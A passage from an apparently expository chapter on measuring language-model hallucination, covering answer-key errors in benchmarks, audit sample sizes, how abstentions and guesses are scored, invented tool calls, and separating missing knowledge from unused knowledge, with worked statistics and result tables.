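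Questions about missing things need care because many tests for hallucination rely on them. Among the "how many" questions in the original PDF set, 14 about absent things had the answer 0, while 56 had the answer "Not answerable", including some with nearly the same form as the first group. A model that always answers "none" or always declines will therefore get some of them wrong. Zhang accepts "none" if the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. In the mug task, if the agent has opened cabinet 3 and found it empty, the right answer is that it contains zero mugs. If the agent hasn't opened the cabinet, the right answer is that it can't tell.

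### Errors in a carefully built test

Li and colleagues took all these precautions, but their benchmark still contained errors. An independent audit flagged 98 of the 59,234 test records. Of these, 42 had conflicting labels, and the inputs of the other 56 also appeared in the development set, which the researchers had used to check their templates. Removing all 98 changed each model's group scores by at most 3.5 points.

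The audit missed most cases of a more common fault. ALFWorld can put several containers or surfaces, such as a countertop and the coffee machine, at one internal location, and the program that built the test recorded only one of them. An agent that had just arrived at the countertop with the mug could therefore have "coffee machine" as its location label. Li and colleagues found this error in 303 of the 8,197 ALFWorld test records with probes when they worked out the labels again from the text alone. Four strong models had each given the location in the text on 297 to 301 of those records, and the benchmark had counted their answers as wrong.

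This kind of error makes misreading look more common than it is, because a model marked wrong on the location no longer counts as having all its facts right. In ALFWorld, 19.0% of Gemma-4-31B's wrong actions came with at least one wrong factual answer. After Li and colleagues removed the 303 records and 95 others with a related fault, the figure fell to 11.5%. For JEV, a commercial model that quickly picks from a list of options, it fell from 33.7% to 29.3%.

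Some of the gold sets of correct actions were incomplete. Li and colleagues replayed every "wrong" action in three simulators and calculated how many steps it added to the shortest remaining plan. Depending on the model and the simulator, 5% to 42% of these actions added none, so they were as good as the listed ones.

The problem was worst for GPT-6.1, the most accurate model in the study. Of the actions marked wrong after it had answered every factual probe correctly, 34% were optimal in ALFWorld, 64% in the gridworld BabyAI and 96% in the cooking games of TextWorld. The replay uses the real game, so a lucky move towards something unseen also counts as optimal. These figures are therefore best read as upper limits on label error.

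An earlier check had not revealed this. Li and colleagues had compared 63 sampled TextWorld items with an exhaustive search of the real game, and all 63 matched. But that result is compatible with faults in almost 5% of states, and if a model rarely makes mistakes, those few states can account for most of its apparent errors.

### Why wrong keys matter more for better models

Suppose the key is wrong for a share λ of the probes, and the model's answers are truly wrong for a share e. To keep things simple, assume that a right answer always fails against a wrong key and that a wrong answer never happens to match one. The measured error rate is then e + λ(1 − e), and the share of measured errors that come from the key is

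λ(1 − e) / (e + λ(1 − e))

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, they cause about 7% of the measured errors for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. The share rises to 21% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, about half at 3%, and three-quarters at 1%. A test that worked well for last year's model can therefore give a misleading diagnosis of this year's more accurate one.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. But the models also made real errors, even on elementary maths problems, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a strong model's last few errors as noise.

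### Rules as written and rules as assumed

A simulator can apply its rules perfectly and still give a strange answer if the person who wrote the rules made a mistake. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked what the situation would be after one or more moves. They used a simulator to work out the right answers. In this language, a fact stops being true on the next turn unless a rule carries it forward.

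The description of a game called *farmers* leaves out two rules that common sense would include, so a player who buys or grows one type of goods loses any other types they hold. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if the missing rules were there, without saying so, and their answers didn't match the simulator's. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, its response identified the missing rules.

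The same thing could happen in a household game with no rule that a washed mug stays clean while the agent carries it. Under the rules as written, the mug is no longer clean when it reaches the coffee machine. A model that answers "clean" is wrong about the game, but it may have read every rule correctly and assumed that one had been left out.

Świechowski and colleagues group such cases as "hallucinated or corrected rules". For diagnosis, it is better to separate hallucinated rules from corrected ones. In another of their games, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. A gap in the rules can't explain that error, because the rules allow movement in only four directions.

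Two extra probes would help to tell these cases apart. One is to ask the model what follows from the written rules, telling it to apply them literally even where they look wrong. The other is to ask whether any rule seems to be missing. Explicit instructions probably make a difference. When Li and colleagues used TextWorld games whose descriptions stated that the cooking rules were unusual, the strong models followed the stated rules in 90–99% of states.

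### How many errors published question sets contain

Researchers often take probes of factual knowledge from a published set, such as SimpleQA, a popular collection of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a question went into the set only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four model answers was wrong.

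Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut this set to 1,000 questions. That doesn't mean three-quarters of the originals were wrong. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with the accuracy of the key:

- 1,231 questions shared a source document with another question.
- 431 were too similar to others. The original set had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded.
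- 809 relied on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies use their content.
- 637 went to balance the topics and types of answer.
- 145 were ambiguous or had sources that disagreed.
- 73 were too easy for the leading models.

The 145 unreliable questions were 12% of the 1,218 that reached that stage. The rate in the original set was probably lower, because when Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions at earlier stages, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. Models are more likely to be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. Selecting hard probes for an agent will raise the share of wrong keys in the same way.

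They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, they accepted any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without removing any questions.

Other sets needed more repair. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 very difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Even so, accuracy rose by 7–10 percentage points on the whole set and by 30–40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. In *FineVerify* (2026), an AI checker flagged suspicious items among 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, and people confirmed errors in 10. The error rate in that sample is at least 5%, since the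 checker may have missed others.

A comparison between two test conditions can be valid even when errors in the answer key make both scores inaccurate. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a review of LVBench, a set of questions about videos, that changed the listed answer to 313 of 1,530 questions. Accuracy rose under every test condition after the corrections, but there was still a gap between models that saw the video and models that didn't.

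### Questions the model may have seen before

A correct answer key isn't enough if the model saw the questions and answers in training. ALFWorld's games are public, so Li and colleagues also generated fresh states in several environments and tested their main findings on them. Gruenbaum and colleagues can create a new company by changing the seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, and can rebuild a company exactly by reusing its seed. With new rooms or companies, a model can't recall particular answers, but it can still recall strategies that work throughout the game.

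Information can also leak from the development set to the test set. Successive steps of one mug run are nearly identical, so a researcher who splits them at random will tune the questions on one step and test on the next. Li and colleagues put all the states from any one game, user or code repository on the same side of the split. Given the 56 repeated inputs, it is also worth checking the texts themselves for duplicates.

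Before the analysis, the researchers froze every question, label and order of options, and recorded a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This prevents unnoticed changes to the answer key after the results come in, but it doesn't ensure that the key is correct. When the researchers later found that some locations were wrong, they kept the frozen labels and reported results with and without the affected records.

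Another approach is to disguise a familiar game. Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in their game rules with random strings, with placeholders such as "term1", or with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". The table shows how often each model exactly predicted the situation after five moves.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
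| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths or more of its successes in every version. A decline also doesn't prove that a model had memorised the games, because meaningful names help a model keep track of the pieces, dictionary words suggest the wrong meanings, and placeholders are easy to mix up.

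Rada and Lisý disguised noughts and crosses more thoroughly. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers form the familiar board when arranged in a magic square. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. In that version, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 90.1% to 77.9%. The other four models did at least as well as on the ordinary game.

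Steady performance doesn't rule out recall either, because the models often recognised the disguised game. GPT-5 nano named the original game in its reasoning summaries in 93% of cases in the first number version and 42% in the harder one. There is some evidence that the models weren't relying on recall alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of cases in the harder version, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. However, it may sometimes have recognised the game without naming it.

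### An audit for a small team

A small team can check a set of probes in five steps:

1. Work out every answer a second way. If the first set of answers came from the simulator, derive the second from the text that the agent read. Where the answers come from code, this costs little. For *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of office agents, the builders re-ran or re-verified every answer automatically.
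2. Give a reviewer only what the model will see, and ask which observation settles the answer. If there isn't one, change the answer to "not known" or drop the probe.
3. Put the probes to several strong models and read every case in which most of them disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of this kind on statistics exams. The researchers reviewed the questions that no model or only one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam.
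4. Draw a random sample from the probes that nobody has flagged, and check them by hand. This is necessary because, as Vendrow and colleagues point out, models can all agree with a bad key.
5. Correct the faults in a new version, score every model again, and publish both sets of results.

The sample size in step 4 depends on how low an error rate the team wants to establish. If a share p of the keys is wrong, the chance of finding no faults in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the team needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p. In the *RealCompanion* audit, for example, people read 119 entries that the checking model had not flagged and found no faulty answers, which puts the error rate among such entries below about 2.5%.

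The team will need a larger sample if it wants to allow for a fault or two:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed with no faults | With one fault | With two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team should choose a column before starting, because extending the sample each time a fault turns up weakens the guarantee. The checks, like the decision states, should come from many different runs. Even 119 checks can be worthwhile. Someone who compared 119 random ALFWorld records from Li and colleagues with the text would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong location.

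The bound on the answer key's error rate should be lower for more accurate agents. If an agent appears to make errors on 4% of steps and the key's error rate could be as high as 1%, up to a quarter of the apparent errors could come from the key. For a more accurate agent, reading every apparent error by hand may take less work than lowering the bound. In that case, the team should also read a random sample of the apparent successes, because reviewing only failures can raise the agent's score but never lower it.

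## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

A researcher with a perfect answer key can still reach the wrong diagnosis, because how they ask a question can change the model's answer, and how they score the replies can change which of two models looks more prone to hallucination.

### One question per request

As the GAMEBoT matches suggested, answering one question can change how a model handles the next, so it is safer to send each question in its own request, with an identical copy of the decision state and without the other questions or their answers.

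Li and colleagues sent several questions in one request, but no question's input included the other questions or their answers. To measure the effect of seeing the other questions, they listed the factual questions, without answers, before asking for the next action on 2,783 states. Most of the fast models they tested gained 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but Torchcast-27B gained 5.4. Listing the questions can therefore change how models rank, because it helps some more than others.

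The wording of a single question can also reveal information. "Where did the agent wash the mug?" implies that the agent washed it, while "Has the agent washed the mug?" leaves this open. Models also differ a lot in how much a superficial paraphrase of their instructions affects them, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a Princeton team's summary of its agent reliability tests. It therefore makes sense to try at least two wordings of each type of probe.

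The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect a model's score. Li and colleagues gave every model the same options in the same order. This treats the models alike, but it doesn't remove the effect of a tendency such as choosing the last option when unsure. If "It had no effect" always comes last, a model with that tendency will seem good at recognizing failed commands. The researcher can instead rotate the options across copies of the question. With three options, three copies put each option in each position once, and every model should get the same three.

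### Repeats, versions and missing answers

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one reply per question may not be representative. The Princeton team found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will almost certainly be right at least once in five attempts but has only a 33% chance of being right all five times. Repeating a question also helps with diagnosis, because ten wrong answers out of ten to "Is the mug clean?" suggest a stable misreading, whereas five wrong out of ten look more like guessing.

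Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. When Li and colleagues asked JEV for the same 2,783 decisions five days later, about 100 of them (3.7%) changed. Someone comparing two prompts should therefore run both at about the same time and record the date, the exact model version, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the reasoning effort (which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering).

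Some questions never get a proper answer, perhaps because the history is too long for the model. Li and colleagues count these as wrong, but also report coverage, the share of states on which the model could take every question. Both figures are needed to interpret the results for Quyet-1.0-Large, which does not accept questions with more than ten options and so cannot take any ALFWorld decision. It chose correctly in 12.9% of all 19,663 states, but in a smaller sample it was right in 80.8% of the 547 states it could answer.

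Counting missing answers as wrong is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy the model. For diagnosis, it is better to leave them out of the error counts, because a rejected request isn't a misreading. The researcher should also record safety refusals separately from replies such as "I can't tell from the record", which are answers about what the model knows.

### What closed and open questions can show

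A closed question lists the possible answers, so a program can mark the reply exactly. It shows whether the model can recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing one because a list that includes "sink basin" may hint at what the sink is for.

An open question, such as "Which fixture cleans a mug here?", shows whether the model can supply the fact itself. The model can also decline to answer, so a false answer is better evidence of hallucination. But someone has to decide whether "on the counter" is close enough to "countertop 2", and longer passages of reasoning are even harder to grade.

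A closed question with the extra option "The record doesn't show this" is a useful compromise. The option must appear on every question, including those with a definite answer, or its presence will reveal the answer.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of closed questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is

c = p + (1 − p)/k

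and solving for p gives

p = (kc − 1)/(k − 1)

If the model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right, p is (4 × 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.6. It probably knew about 60 answers and guessed on 40, getting 10 of those right by luck. With two options, the same 70 right answers suggest it knew about 40 and guessed on 60.

The formula assumes that the model either can identify the right answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then picks at random between the other two, will score 50%. The formula counts this as identifying the right answer to a third of the questions, although the model had to guess on every one.

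Misreading breaks the assumption in the other direction. Suppose a model is asked "Is the mug clean or dirty?" in 100 states, each just after a failed attempt to wash the mug. If it gets only 30 right, the formula gives p = −0.4, which is impossible for a share. A pure guesser would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tests. The model must be drawing a wrong conclusion from something in its input, and a correction for guessing would hide this.

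The correction also applies only to totals, so it can't identify which answers were lucky. That matters when the researcher wants to know whether a model had all its facts right in one state, because a model that guesses on four yes-or-no probes gets them all right one time in 16. Asking rotated copies reduces the problem, since a model that guesses has only a 1 in 27 chance of picking the right answer in all three copies of a three-option question.

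### Counting abstentions

When a model may decline to answer, there are at least three ways to calculate how often it is wrong. The table compares three imaginary models on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong | 180 | 50 | 80 |
| Declined | 120 | 450 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of all replies | 18% | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 20.5% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
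| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 52 | 45 | 82 |

Model B has lower error rates than model A on all three measures, but it gives 200 fewer right answers. Model C gives less than half as many wrong answers as A, yet its third error rate is higher because it nearly always guesses when it lacks the answer. The ranking of B and C reverses depending on whether the researcher divides wrong answers by all replies or only by the questions attempted.

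False answers as a share of all replies estimate how often someone relying on the model receives a false statement, which matters most for an agent that acts on its own beliefs. The rate among questions not answered correctly measures how the model behaves when it lacks the answer. This second rate can rise as the model learns more. If model A learns the answers to 60 of the 120 questions it used to decline, the rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the model gives no more false answers than before.

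For some questions, such as what an unopened cabinet contains, the right answer is to decline. The researcher should report scores on these questions separately, because a model that declines everything gets them all right, and a combined score would partly hide its failure on the rest.

### Current figures from AA-Omniscience

The choice of denominator makes a large difference on a widely reported test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired others that were ambiguous or wrong, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. A language model,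 GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each open answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the third rate in the table above:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. On an earlier version of the page, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first with 1%. Small models tend to know fewer facts, so a low rate on this measure doesn't mean a model is a good source of facts.

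Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

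A model's rate also changes with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, while the results page lists 4% at medium effort. The two figures were published at different times, so effort may not be the only difference. At maximum effort, the same article reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

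That 59% is not comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, because the firm changed the test in between. The September comparison between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor is more informative because it used one version of the test. The rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly, so OpenAI had evidently reduced guessing without teaching the model many more facts.

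Models have improved greatly on this test in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first for both accuracy and net score, with a hallucination rate of 88%.

### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

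Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the mug is in one of six closed cabinets and the question is which one. A guess earns 1/6 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

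Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs w points, a model that has a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)w

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the grader sets w = t/(1 − t). With a penalty of one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure. The right penalty depends on how much harm a false answer does. In the table above, model A beats model B until a wrong answer costs about 1.5 points, and B is better after that.

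The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but new scoring rules that penalize wrong answers will help only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has accurate confidence on average but no way to choose which questions to decline. The Princeton team found this weakness in agents. The agents' stated confidence has come closer to their real success rate, but on some benchmarks they have become worse at predicting which tasks they will complete.

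The fall from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models shows that a developer can reduce guessing considerably, but not that a change in scoring was the reason.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Some probes refer to something that isn't there. In the mug task, a researcher could tell the agent to start the dishwasher in a kitchen that has none. The right reply is that there is no dishwasher, and a reply that describes a finished washing cycle is a hallucination.

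*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind for software tools, the functions that a model can call to look something up or carry out an action. For the test, SimpleToolHalluBench, the researchers chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write requests that a model could fulfil only with one particular tool. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. The model being tested then receives each request without the necessary tool. In one condition it has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather. Another language model judges whether the reply invents a tool or misuses the one provided.

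| Model | Version | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
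| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training the model to reason before calling tools had a far larger effect than training it to call them directly, even with the same data and reward rule. Rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school maths problems, so practice with tools can't be the whole explanation. The model hadn't simply stopped following instructions either, since its score on a standard test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

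Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely linked to the increase. This is plausible, but among the tool-trained models, the version that reasoned first may have invented more tools because it had more thoroughly learned the habit of calling them. It learned its task much better than the other version, with its reward rising from 0.22 to 0.45 while the other's rose from 0.22 to 0.28.

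A model that always replied "I have no tool for that" would get a perfect score, so the test needs a companion set in which the right tool is available. The definition is also broad, since calling a real but useless calculator is arguably just a wrong decision, unless the model then reports a temperature as if the calculator had returned it.

Telling the tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented replies lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but that is too strong a conclusion from two remedies tried on one small model.

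The AA-Omniscience results, which concern facts rather than tools, are mixed on whether more reasoning leads to more invention. Gemini 4 Carbon's higher rate of guessing at high effort fits the pattern, but Gemini 4 Argon's rate at high effort was 4%, which shows that a model can reason extensively and still rarely guess.

### Margins of error

A score from a sample of questions is only an estimate. For a share p of n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

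1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A answered 180 of 1,000 questions wrong, or 18%, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. Its 60% rate has a wider margin of 5.5 points because it is based on only 300 questions. When a model knows more of the answers, fewer questions are left for measuring how it behaves when it doesn't know.

This formula works badly for small counts. With 2 wrong answers out of 50, it gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4%, and part of that range is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids the problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

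(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 out of 50, this gives 1.1% to 13.5%.

Both formulas assume independent answers, but five probes about one state are not independent. If the model misreads "Nothing happens.", it may get the questions about the last command, the mug and the agent's progress wrong together. With m questions per state and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of questions is

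n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 200 states with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. They then give only as much information as about 455 independent questions, and the margin of error on 18% grows from 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Asking each question ten times doesn't produce 10,000 independent questions either.

Li and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ. A program draws whole games at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and then recalculates the score. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole games keeps related states and questions together.

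When two models answer the same questions, the researcher should compare them question by question. Suppose one model is wrong on 180 of 1,000 questions and the other on 150. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 3.0 points with a margin of 3.3, so it could be chance. Now suppose that both models fail on the same 120 questions. Only the first fails on another 60, and only the second on another 30. The 120 shared failures say nothing about which model is better. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only one model gets wrong, the margin is

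1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 60 and c = 30, this is 1.9 points, so the difference of 3.0 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If several questions share a state, the researcher can apply the cluster bootstrap to the difference instead.

The same argument applies to the smallest effect in the table of tool hallucinations. Qwen3-8B's rates of 4.1% and 5.4% without any tool correspond to 12 and 16 of the 296 requests. The evidence for an effect would be strongest if reasoning caused four new failures and prevented none. But even if reasoning made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The rise from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool is 61 requests, far too many to attribute to chance.

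## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge that is not used

Suppose the agent in the mug task puts the dirty mug in the microwave to clean it. A simple test is to ask the model "Which fixture cleans a mug?" without showing it the game record. If it names the microwave, it has a knowledge gap. If it names the sink, it had the right fact but didn't use it, which is a known-fact error. Teaching the model more facts can fix only a knowledge gap. The same comparison works for facts that an agent reads in its own record, but most of the evidence so far concerns facts from training and steps in maths problems.

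### Two facts in one question

Early tests of this kind used questions that join two facts. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model must know that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that the models often failed the combined question even when they answered both parts correctly, and called this the compositionality gap.

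Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models. They measured how often a model got the combination wrong when it had got both parts right. On four tasks with 100 examples each, this rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

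Reasoning probably helps because a model that has written down "John Boyne" needs only one more fact, while a model that answers immediately has to find the name and use it without writing anything. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that the second step, using the name, is the bottleneck. Larger models show clearer internal signs of having found the first fact, but they are hardly better at using it.

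### TrapQA: two similar scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a much larger test, TrapQA, in which the model has to tell two similar scientists apart. They collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, listing such things as occupation, field, awards and education. After removing the names, they used a program to turn each profile into a list of numbers (an embedding) and gave each pair of scientists the score

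similarity × m / (m + 7)

where m is the number of attributes in the shorter profile. The second factor marks down pairs that look alike only because their profiles are short. A pair keeps half its similarity if m is 7 and three-quarters if m is 21.

For each of the 2,958 highest-scoring pairs, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In one question, the description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, but the person "never received the Nobel Prize in Physics", so the answer is Witten. The researchers removed 33 faulty items, which left 2,925 questions.

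For each question, the researchers ask the model two probe questions in separate conversations. For this question, the probes are "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and "Did Edward Witten receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" The correct answers determine which of the two names to choose, so the probes are sufficient in the sense used for agents' decisions.

Hu, Tong and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning, without web search. In the main condition, they gave the model only the two names and the question. In a second condition, they added both profiles.

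| Model and setting | Error rate, names only | Error rate with profiles | Both probes right | Error rate when both are right | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
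| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 0% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

With names only, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. With profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. The models can therefore compare two scientists when the facts are in the prompt, but have difficulty recalling the right fact and applying it. This also means that supplying facts can prevent errors even when the model already knows them. If a household agent stops misusing the microwave once its prompt includes a manual, this doesn't show that it hadn't known what the sink was for.

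Hu, Tong and colleagues count every wrong choice as a hallucination, but the model cannot decline to answer, so their results, like HalluWorld's, are best read as error rates.

### Two ways to read the same errors

The row for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort comes from these counts:

| Probes answered correctly | Questions | Wrong choices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,233 | 424 | 18.99% |
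| One | 667 | 266 | 39.88% |
| Neither | 25 | 9 | 36.00% |
| All questions | 2,925 | 699 | 23.90% |

The model answered both probes correctly in 424 of the 699 errors (60.66%). It was still about twice as likely to fail when it missed at least one probe, with an error rate of 39.74% compared with 18.99% when it got both right. Quoting only one of these results can make missing knowledge seem either unimportant or decisive.

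At low effort, better use of knowledge might remove more errors than new knowledge would. If the model learned every fact but used its knowledge no better than before, its error rate on all the questions would be 18.99%, and it would make about 555 errors instead of 699. If it learned nothing new but always used the facts it had, it would make 275. At high effort, new knowledge is the more promising remedy. Learning every fact would leave about 77 of the 182 errors, while perfect use of known facts would leave 116. These estimates assume that the questions are otherwise equally hard, which is doubtful, since questions about obscure scientists may be harder in other ways too.

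The share of known-fact errors also depends on how much the model knows. If K is the share of questions with both probes right, a the error rate on those questions and b the error rate on the rest, the share is

K·a / (K·a + (1 − K)·b)

If Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort knew both facts for 97% of the questions instead of 76%, with a and b unchanged, its share of known-fact errors would rise from 61% to 94%, even though it would be no worse at using what it knows. The Gemini rows have a similar explanation. At low effort, 78% of Gemini's errors were known-fact errors, but only because it knew nearly everything. When it knew both facts, it got just 2% of the questions wrong, compared with 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. To compare how well models use their knowledge, researchers should compare a, the error rate when both probes are right.

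Because the probes are yes-or-no questions, lucky guesses could inflate the number of questions with both probes right. In every pair of probes, one correct answer is yes and the other is no. A model that guesses on both, with any fixed tendency towards yes or no, is therefore equally likely to get both right or both wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both wrong on only 25 questions at low effort, so double guesses probably account for about 25 of the 2,233 questions with both right. It may have known one fact and guessed the other in many more cases, but those can't be identified from a single answer to each probe.

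A flawed question can also mislead a model that knows both decisive facts, if a detail in the description fits only the wrong scientist. The near-zero error rates with profiles suggest that such questions are uncommon. But a few of them, like a few wrong answer keys, could account for many of Gemini's 57 known-fact errors at low effort. Gemini also wrote the questions, which makes its lead over the other models hard to interpret.

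### Does frequency explain the errors?

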